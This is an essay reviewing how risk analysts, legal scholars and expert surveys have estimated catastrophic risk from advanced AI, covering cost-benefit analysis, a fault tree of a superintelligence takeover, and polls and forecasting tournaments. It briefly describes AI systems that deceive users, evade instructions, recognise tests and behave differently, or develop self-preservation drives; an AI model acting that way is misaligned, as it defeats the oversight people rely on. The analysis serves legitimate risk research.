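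Posner also blamed the professions. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he wrote that the law was doing little to control these risks, and that the social sciences were doing no better, apart from economists' work on global warming. He did not want to leave the matter to scientists, and wanted more lawyers to become as comfortable with science as antitrust lawyers are with economics. Few antitrust lawyers are economists, but they know some economics and work with people who know more. Collins and Evans would call this kind of familiarity interactional expertise.

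His other remedies included a carbon tax, new telescopes to track asteroids, and a "Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response". According to the book site Complete Review, several of his proposals would be relatively easy to carry out. The synopsis at the bookseller Powell's also lists unprecedented international cooperation, which would be very difficult.

### Putting a price on the end of the world

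Posner's main tool was cost-benefit analysis, and his clearest example was a collider that started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some physicists had considered whether its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely.

According to Parson, Posner valued a life at $50,000 instead of the usual few million, because he believed that people care much less about very small risks. At that value, six billion deaths, doubled to allow for future people who would never live, came to a loss of $600 trillion. Posner put the chance of a collider disaster at one in ten million a year, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years with future losses discounted at 3%. He calculated that the collider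 was worth $400 million more than it cost if the risk was ignored, so including the risk turned that gain into a $100 million loss.

The answer depends almost entirely on the probability. Two teams of physicists, at Brookhaven and at the European laboratory CERN, had published upper limits that differed enormously:

| Annual chance of disaster | Source | Expected loss over ten years | Net value of the collider |
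|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven, lowest limit | $10,000 | +$400 million |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN limit | $10 million | +$390 million |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven, main limit | $10 billion | about −$10 billion |

The physicists at least had some evidence, since cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Parson nevertheless concluded that the calculation helped to frame the question but not to answer it. Lisa Heinzerling (2005), in *The Accidental Environmentalist*, thought that Posner's own account of scientific and ethical uncertainty undermined the method he insisted on using.

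Posner also worked backwards, dividing society's annual spending on preventing a disaster by the loss it would cause, and treated the result as the annual probability that would justify the spending. He did not do this for AI, but the same method can be applied. If the Singularity Institute's budget of $541,080 had been the world's entire spending on the problem, it would have been about right for a one-in-1.1-billion annual chance of losing $600 trillion. Anyone who thought the danger greater would have had to conclude that the world was spending too little.

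Parson pointed out that this shortcut leaves out whether the money would achieve anything. Suppose that spending *E* reduces the probability *P* of a loss *L* according to *P* = *kE*^(−*a*), where *a* measures how well the spending works. The budget that minimises the total cost is then *E* = *aPL*, so Posner's rule is correct only when *a* = 1. If nobody knows of a measure that works, *a* is close to zero, and so is the best budget, however large the loss. For this reason, a sceptic in 2010 could have accepted that advanced AI was dangerous and still declined to pay for research on it.

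The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) suggested a partial answer in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He argued that when regulators know little about an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor buys an option. Early research on controlling AI fits this description because it would mainly produce measures people could use if the danger proved real.

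But a society cannot buy every such option. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that when there are several possible catastrophes, it may be wrong to avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. The risks of AI therefore have to be weighed against those of pandemics and nuclear terrorism, which requires a probability for each. Fischhoff considered this the weakest part of Posner's case. He asked how anyone can know that society is doing too little about some risks and too much about others if nobody knows how large the risks are.

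### What risk analysts had to work with

Risk analysts usually estimate probabilities either by counting past events or by dividing a system into parts, finding out how often each part fails, and calculating how failures could combine.

Peter Taylor's chapter on insurance in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) gives a good example of estimating risk from past records. Dutch engineers had tide records going back to 1880. Because extreme values in many systems follow a regular statistical pattern, the engineers could use these records to estimate the height of a flood far worse than any on record. They built their dikes for a level that the sea should exceed only once in 10,000 years. By the time Taylor wrote, computer models also let insurers estimate the risks of many natural catastrophes to within a factor of about ten. Taylor thought these methods would fall short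 for new technologies, which "lack an evidential loss history". He described the risks of machine intelligence as largely unrecognised.

The second method needs a design to analyse. A nuclear engineer can list the valves, pumps and control rods in a reactor and look up how often each fails. In 2010 nobody knew what advanced AI would be made of, so there were no components to test. There was also no agreement on what counted as a failure, since many AI researchers doubted that a system could have dangerous aims.

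### Questions that science cannot answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg had called such problems "trans-scientific", meaning questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer.

His best-known example concerns radiation. Experiments had found that a dose of 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, which was close to the limit regulators then allowed for the public, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Checking this directly would take about eight billion mice for 95% confidence, and 195 million even for 60%. Nobody will ever run an experiment that large, although the question has a definite answer.

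Weinberg made the same point about reactor accidents. An engineer may calculate that a catastrophic accident has a probability of one in ten million per reactor per year, but nobody can build 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years to test that estimate. Nobody can prove, either, that the engineer has thought of every way a reactor could fail.

He distinguished three reasons why science may be unable to answer, and in 2010 the risk from AI involved all of them:

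- **The experiment is impractical.** Nobody could build advanced AI many times over and count the disasters. For a jet engine, engineers can test a full-scale prototype, but a full-scale prototype of an AI system that could overpower humanity would itself be the danger.
- **The subject is too variable.** Social scientists can predict the average behaviour of large groups much better than the decision of one leader. The outcome might depend on what a single company or government did.
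- **The question is about values.** No experiment can show which aims an AI system ought to have, or how much risk is worth taking for the benefits.

Part of the first problem has since become ordinary science. Researchers can now put a language model into the same situation thousands of times and count how often it deceives its user or evades an instruction. They still have to extrapolate from existing systems to more capable ones, as the radiation biologists had to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. Unlike mice, a more capable system may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The second and third problems have hardly changed.

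Weinberg recommended handling trans-scientific questions through adversary procedures, such as the hearings at which opponents of a reactor could cross-examine its builders. Scientists would first settle what they could, and a board would then hear both sides on the rest. He thought peer review works for scientific questions but cannot settle trans-scientific ones. If he was right, a minister who waits for a scientific consensus on the whole risk from AI may never get one.

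### Law, business and government before 2014

The evidence on what policy institutions were doing about advanced AI before 2014 is patchy, though it is best for law. In *Accelerating AI*, John McGinnis (2010) wrote that AI had "not bulked large in legal scholarship", and cited as an exception a 1992 article on whether an AI system could serve as a trustee. McGinnis, a professor at Northwestern University, taught a joint seminar on law and accelerating technology, so the subject was not completely absent from law schools. For business, Taylor's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* reports that the World Economic Forum's 2006 survey of global risks rated no technological risk as severe. The US government was interested in AI as a source of military power. By McGinnis's figures, its fleet of Predator drones grew from 10 in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. This evidence does not rule out that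 a government department or school of public policy had studied the loss of control.

Bostrom offered a broader measure in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He counted papers in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found far fewer on human extinction than on dung beetles. The comparison is crude, because a paper on nuclear winter or asteroid impacts may never mention extinction, and dung beetles are easy to study and useful to farmers. A sceptic could say that researchers sensibly choose subjects on which they can make progress. The count supports Posner's complaint that academics gave the subject little attention, but it doesn't show how much attention AI in particular deserved.

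McGinnis took the prospect of advanced AI seriously but, unusually, opposed regulating it. He thought that computer hardware would probably match the capacity of the human brain between 2025 and 2030, and that fears of an AI takeover were exaggerated because they assumed machines would share the human desire for power. He considered indifference to human welfare the more realistic danger. He argued that regulation would be impossible to enforce, because a nuclear bomb requires a large industrial base that inspectors can look for, but AI research "can be done in a garage". He also thought that a country that gave up AI research would hand an advantage to its worst rivals.

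He proposed instead that the government fund research on "friendly AI", a term he took from the Singularity Institute. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose the projects, as the US National Institutes of Health do for medical research. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. The plan was sensible and cheap, but peer review needs reviewers who have worked on the subject, as medical reviewers usually have. Hardly anyone outside a few small institutes had worked on friendly AI.

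### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum (2017), was the most systematic attempt to apply standard risk analysis. It used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers developed for systems such as nuclear power plants. The analyst puts the disaster at the top and works downwards, asking at each level what would have to happen to cause the event above. An AND gate means all the causes below it are necessary, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

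Their scenario follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and it does so repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than they are. It then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. An AND gate connects six conditions, so removing any one of them would prevent the disaster:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
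2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail.
5. The system does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum divide several of these conditions further. A seed AI might have a new design, or it might be an emulation of a human brain, which would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running it. The AI's goals might be unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, because the theory is wrong, because of a coding error, or because an adversary interferes. The diagram also shows where people could intervene. Review boards might stop a risky project, and safety research might make condition 4 less likely.

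Barrett and Baum deliberately left probabilities out of the model because rigorous estimates would have needed much more research. They were also uncertain about its structure. They listed four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI, such as stable goals or openness to later correction, but could not say whether one would be enough or all four were necessary, so they labelled the gate at that point "AND/OR?".

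That uncertainty can greatly change the estimated risk. If each of the four kinds of measure has an even chance of failing, independently of the others, and any one of them is enough for safety, the chance of trouble is 1 in 16, or about 6%, because all four would have to fail. If all four are necessary, the chance is 15 in 16, or about 94%. Even a risk analyst who knew the exact failure rate of every measure would need to know which case applied before giving the minister an estimate.

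Barrett and Baum argued that AI does not differ fundamentally from other technological risks, because it too involves sequences of events that people can map and interrupt. Their diagram partly supports this, and it makes disagreements easier to locate, as Chalmers's numbered premises did. But they took its structure from the published literature, chiefly Bostrom and a few other writers, so it could not provide an independent check on those writers. It also covers only one kind of disaster and leaves out the slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes.

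### Borrowing the technical facts

A policy scholar could reasonably object to the demand for expertise on AI. Scholars of environmental policy rely on specialists to measure the ozone layer, and those who study drug regulation rely on specialists to run clinical trials. The policy scholars contribute knowledge of institutions, incentives and law. Posner's antitrust lawyers work the same way.

Borrowing from other fields works when specialists can correct the borrower, as they did in reviews of *Catastrophe*. Parson, who knew the research on climate change, found that an arithmetic error had made one probability ten times too small and that Posner had overlooked about $3 billion of spending. Posner had also accepted the claim that climate scientists exaggerate the danger to get funding, which Parson rejected as nonsense. Fischhoff complained that Posner's conclusions about human judgment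 often did not match the psychological research and that he gave similar weight to sources of very different quality.

McGinnis had much less expert work to draw on. He wrote that an AI system's indifference to people would be "much more easily cured" than malevolence, because programmers could make the system weigh human values. He cited the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* for this, though Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 that programmers could easily get such values wrong. A scholar of climate policy can check a comparable claim against large official assessments. The nearest equivalent for AI was the 2009 AAAI panel, which had published its conclusion without the reasons. McGinnis cited the *New York Times* article about the panel, but only as an example of concern about computer-driven warfare.

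Law scholars later took up the minister's problem directly. Edward Rubin's *Beneficial Precaution* asks what policy makers should do when some specialists predict a catastrophic "singularity" and others dismiss it as science fiction. Outsiders largely cannot understand modern technical fields, so policy makers cannot settle the dispute by studying the evidence themselves. This is a question about institutions, which more facts from computer scientists will not answer.

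### The start of AI governance research

Around 2016 a few researchers began to study how to govern advanced AI as a subject of its own. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, 2020), a chapter whose first version dates from 2016, identifies features that would make this technology unusual and derives from them what good policy should achieve. For example, everyone would share the risk of developing superintelligence, whether or not they had agreed to it, so the chapter concludes that everyone should also share in the benefits. Its "vector field" approach describes which direction would be an improvement from wherever a government or company starts, rather than what an ideal world government would look like.

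Dafoe, a political scientist, then set out a much longer programme in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), from Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He divided the subject into the technical landscape; the politics of AI among firms, states and publics; and what ideal governance would look like. The first part relied on computer science, but the other two needed people who understood arms races, treaties and regulation.

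The clearest example of what such people added concerns McGinnis's argument that regulation was futile. He assumed that building advanced AI would not require much equipment, but modern AI turned out to need huge numbers of specialised chips. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues worked out the political consequences in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large data centres are hard to hide, governments can count chips and deny people access to them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Computer scientists knew that large models needed many chips, but it took knowledge of supply chains, export controls and inspection to see that this gave governments a means of control that McGinnis had thought impossible. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses computing power in this way. It presumes that a general-purpose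 model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

By 2025 researchers also had far more material to analyse, and governments had begun to appoint their own scientific panels. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists classifications of AI risk that draw on reported incidents, technical standards, legislation and government policies, as well as reviews of the academic literature. It continues the work on pathways to catastrophe that Barrett and Baum began, and notes that discussions of such risks sometimes lead to different recommendations.

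Policy scholars can now compare real laws instead of hypothetical ones, and they know a good deal about which rules a government could enforce, but much less about how dangerous the regulated systems are. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is an administrative convenience. Better methods steadily reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, so a model just below the threshold may be as capable as last year's model just above it. Nobody has calculated the probability of catastrophe for models on either side of the threshold, and a regulator who wants such a figure still has to ask people for their opinions.

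## Polls of AI experts, 2011 to 2013, and their successors

A poll is the simplest way to collect such opinions, but the result can depend largely on who is polled. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 participants thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought machines would never do so. In 2009, 21 people polled at a conference on AGI typically gave a 50% chance that AI would do Nobel-quality research by 2045.

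*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes these polls and a much older one. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Some computer scientists had opinions about the danger decades before Karnofsky looked for them, but Michie reported those opinions in one sentence, without the scientists' reasons.

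### Four groups of experts

In 2011 Bostrom and Sandberg questioned 35 people at a conference. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom ran a larger poll with Vincent Müller, a philosopher who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 answers.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" for their survey to avoid terms that belonged to one camp, such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence". They defined it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents then assumed that such a machine would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely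 bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
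| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

These figures come from the paper itself. AI Impacts' web summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, lists 2040 for the most-cited authors, apparently because someone copied the line for all groups combined.

On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise on the poll's questions at 5.85 on average and their expertise in technical AI work at 6.26. They thus thought they knew nearly as much about a machine that nobody had built as about existing technology. When asked which research approaches might contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science. Fewer chose neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) or large datasets (36%), the three things modern AI has turned out to depend on most.

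### Why the groups disagreed about catastrophe

The groups roughly agreed on dates, but the two conference groups thought an existential catastrophe about three times as likely as the other two did. Müller and Bostrom call the conference groups "theoretical" and the others "technical". A sceptic could conclude that people who build AI understand its risks better than people who theorise about it.

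That view is hard to maintain, because the paper also states that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work, and they were the most worried group. They differed from the most-cited authors mainly in what they were trying to build and in how fast they expected progress to be once they had built it. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence will follow within thirty years has more reason to expect an extreme outcome than someone who is 50% sure.

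Self-selection probably explains much of the rest. People who attend a conference on AGI already take it seriously, and people with no interest in the subject rarely answer a questionnaire about it. This effect can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event at Harvard where, before anyone had spoken, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was about 50%. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

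Who ran the poll also affected who answered it. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised one of the Oxford conferences and hosted the other. The participants therefore knew who was asking, and they answered far more often than the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors did. Some people refused because they knew who was asking. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Müller's conference and a famous critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show what the others thought.

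The headline figure was an average 18% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome across all respondents, but 115 of the 170 answers came from the conferences. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the average to about 12%. Neither figure represents the opinion of "AI experts", because there was no list of them from which to draw a fair sample.

### The Armstrong and Sotala paper

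Armstrong and Sotala took their 95 dated predictions from a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had gathered the statements from literature published since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

The paper compared 62 predictions by supposed experts with 33 by supposed non-experts. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones. The graphs of the two sets looked almost the same, and both resembled a graph of 15 predictions that had already failed.

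This comparison rested on the misread column. Grace explained that the column's label, "expert authority", seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. The other 33 predictions included many by experts who did give reasons. Exactly 62 predictions had the label, which revealed the mistake. The paper had actually found that predictions with a stated argument looked much like predictions without one, which is interesting but provides little evidence about expertise.

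Armstrong's regrouped figures also cover futurists and other people:

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

For the nearer dates, AGI researchers' forecasts were closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. AGI researchers may have known something the others did not, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to make a career of it. Neither the table nor Müller and Bostrom's poll provides a way to separate these explanations.

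The comparison with failed predictions is also weak, because any collection of predictions that had failed by 2012 will consist of fairly short-range forecasts. A forecast made in 1970 for the year 2070, for example, could not have failed by then.

Several of the paper's arguments, including the one about missing feedback, do not depend on the faulty column. The paper also tested a popular joke that AI researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support the joke, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which the authors could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death.

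Armstrong and Sotala's most useful distinction is between "grind", which is steady work with known methods, and "insight". People can forecast grind fairly well, as engineers did with the growth of computing power. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come, and their example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They argued that anyone who predicts AI by extrapolating computing power must first show that no new insight is needed, and that most forecasters had skipped this step.

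### Surveys of machine-learning authors

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, chose its experts more simply, by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever they thought about the future. The sample therefore didn't depend on whom the pollsters knew, and the survey could be repeated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the first, from 2016.

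| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, in all three years. In 2023, 58% of respondents put that chance at 5% or more. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the AAAI panel's advice in 2009 to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Yet 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

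The sampling rule selects people who know machine learning, but only some of them know much about the questions. In 2023, 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people, and 10.3% about AI's social effects. Those who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities of disaster. Seniority made little difference. In every round, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, a difference that is hard to explain by technical knowledge.

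About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts paid them, kept the invitation vague about the subject, and found that most groups responded at similar rates, so self-selection is probably much milder than in Müller and Bostrom's poll. The choice of conferences is more contentious. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers at those conferences study how AI affects people, which arguably makes them better qualified than the average machine-learning author. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's organisation, partly funded the survey, so it was again paying for evidence on a question on which it had a view.

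### How the wording changes the answer

The last two columns of the table describe almost the same event. In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour means that they can do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. But respondents put full automation 104 years after high-level machine intelligence in the 2022 survey, and 69 years after it in the 2023 survey.

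Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have made the automation of all occupations seem more distant.

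Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, some respondents named the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, and their answers implied that the chance would reach 50% in 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers, so a different mix of question forms would have produced a different date.

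The questions about extinction have a similar problem. In 2023 one random group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16%. A separate random group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second probability should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. The second group's median was probably higher because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

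Laypeople can be far less consistent. Grace and colleagues cite work by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the researchers first gave the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but nobody has shown that their estimate would stay near 5% if the question were varied in the same way.

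A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers did not match the headlines about existential danger. This is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about false information, which 86% of respondents in 2023 considered a substantial or extreme concern. Researchers will look preoccupied with extinction if a poll asks only about that, and indifferent to it if a poll asks only for their greatest worry.

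### Why researchers disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tried to find out what explains experts' estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field wrote to 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses.

Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought the catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to raise much the same objection in 2014, and was impressed when he saw none do so. Many may have held the view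 without writing it down.

Field also asked how well respondents knew eight technical concepts. The percentages below had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

| Concept | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem (making AI pursue human values and interests) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of different goals to require the same means) | 63% |
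| Markov random fields (a statistical model used in machine learning) | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is the later name for the pattern Omohundro described in 2007. Only 21% of respondents knew the term fairly well or very well, although the idea is a central step in the argument for concern. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the proportion who had heard of the term. Some respondents may have known the idea under another name, and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

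Respondents who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated is 0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

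Field's own experiment counts against the explanation. Respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one news article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of the effect of real familiarity, but if ignorance of the argument were the main obstacle, the warning by Stuart Russell, which stated the argument clearly, should have had some visible effect.

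The sample also included a few AI safety researchers, many of them from the fellowship that supported Field's work. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, such as 1.86 and 4.29, so there were probably seven of them. Academics made up about two-thirds of the sample and are a better guide to the wider field. They were almost evenly divided on whether the risks are overstated, but mostly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

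### The forecasts in late 2026

None of the median dates has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether they were right. As of December 2026, machines cannot do every task better than people, and respondents in 2023 gave only a 10% chance that they could by 2027. But the median date in the 2023 survey was thirteen years earlier than in the survey fourteen months before, with ChatGPT released in between. Forecasters who understood where the technology was going should not have needed to move their estimate so far after one year's news.

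Some of the intermediate forecasts have already proved badly wrong. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, which puts the mathematics no earlier than 2043. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In a 2025 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving any of these problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81%.

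Armstrong and Sotala had written that the age of the Riemann hypothesis suggested it was probably not about to be solved. It was solved fourteen years later, which supports their larger point that nobody can predict when an insight will come. The proof also complicates their distinction between insight and routine effort, because companies had built the system that helped to find it largely by adding computing power and data to known methods. Only 27% of Field's respondents had agreed that existing approaches to machine learning could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. One proof does not meet that definition, but the other respondents' doubt now looks much less secure.

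The median respondent in 2023 gave even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument assumed that AI would do nearly all research and development and that progress would then become more than ten times faster within five years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports some direct evidence from the research organisation METR, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. This is far below a tenfold acceleration, but people are still doing part of the work.

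Pollsters could also count AI companies' employees as experts, since they can see systems that most academics cannot. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies stated that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. People who sign a statement select themselves even more strongly than people who answer a poll. Some of the signatories also own shares in the companies, though this would more naturally lead them to play down a danger that might bring restrictions.

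Opinion in the wider field may be moving in the same direction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys worded their questions differently, which may account for some of the increase.

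## Forecasting tournaments: specialists against generalists

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for a list of events, and the organisers score each forecast once the outcome is clear. Pollsters also record what experts believe, but they rarely check who was right. Tournaments test expertise directly, because specialists who understand a subject should forecast it better than capable outsiders.

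The largest tournament on catastrophic risk ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock leads with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The rest were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in Tetlock's earlier tournaments on questions such as foreign elections and the price of gold.

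### Who counted as an expert

Superforecasters had a record that anyone could check, but the institute had no such record for experts. Karger, its research director, described how it recruited experts in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which were experts and on what subjects. Karger called "expert" a "very amorphous concept" and the resulting group a convenience sample.

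About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted in comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Many of the experts therefore had ties to the community whose judgment a sceptic would want to test. Three superforecasters also told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

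### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The institute then merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with one another, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. It gave cash prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. Participants wrote more than five million words.

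Rewarding accuracy was harder. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly. Scott Alexander added in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that nobody can collect a prize after human extinction.

For the nearer questions, the institute set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. For the distant ones, it paid people to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Karger and his co-workers had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. People who tried to match superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

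The tournament participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right. Skill at predicting a group's views is a sign of accuracy only if the group is accurate, and nobody knows whether superforecasters are accurate about events eighty years away. Superforecasters may also predict one another well because they have worked together before.

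### What the two sides estimated

The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Event | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
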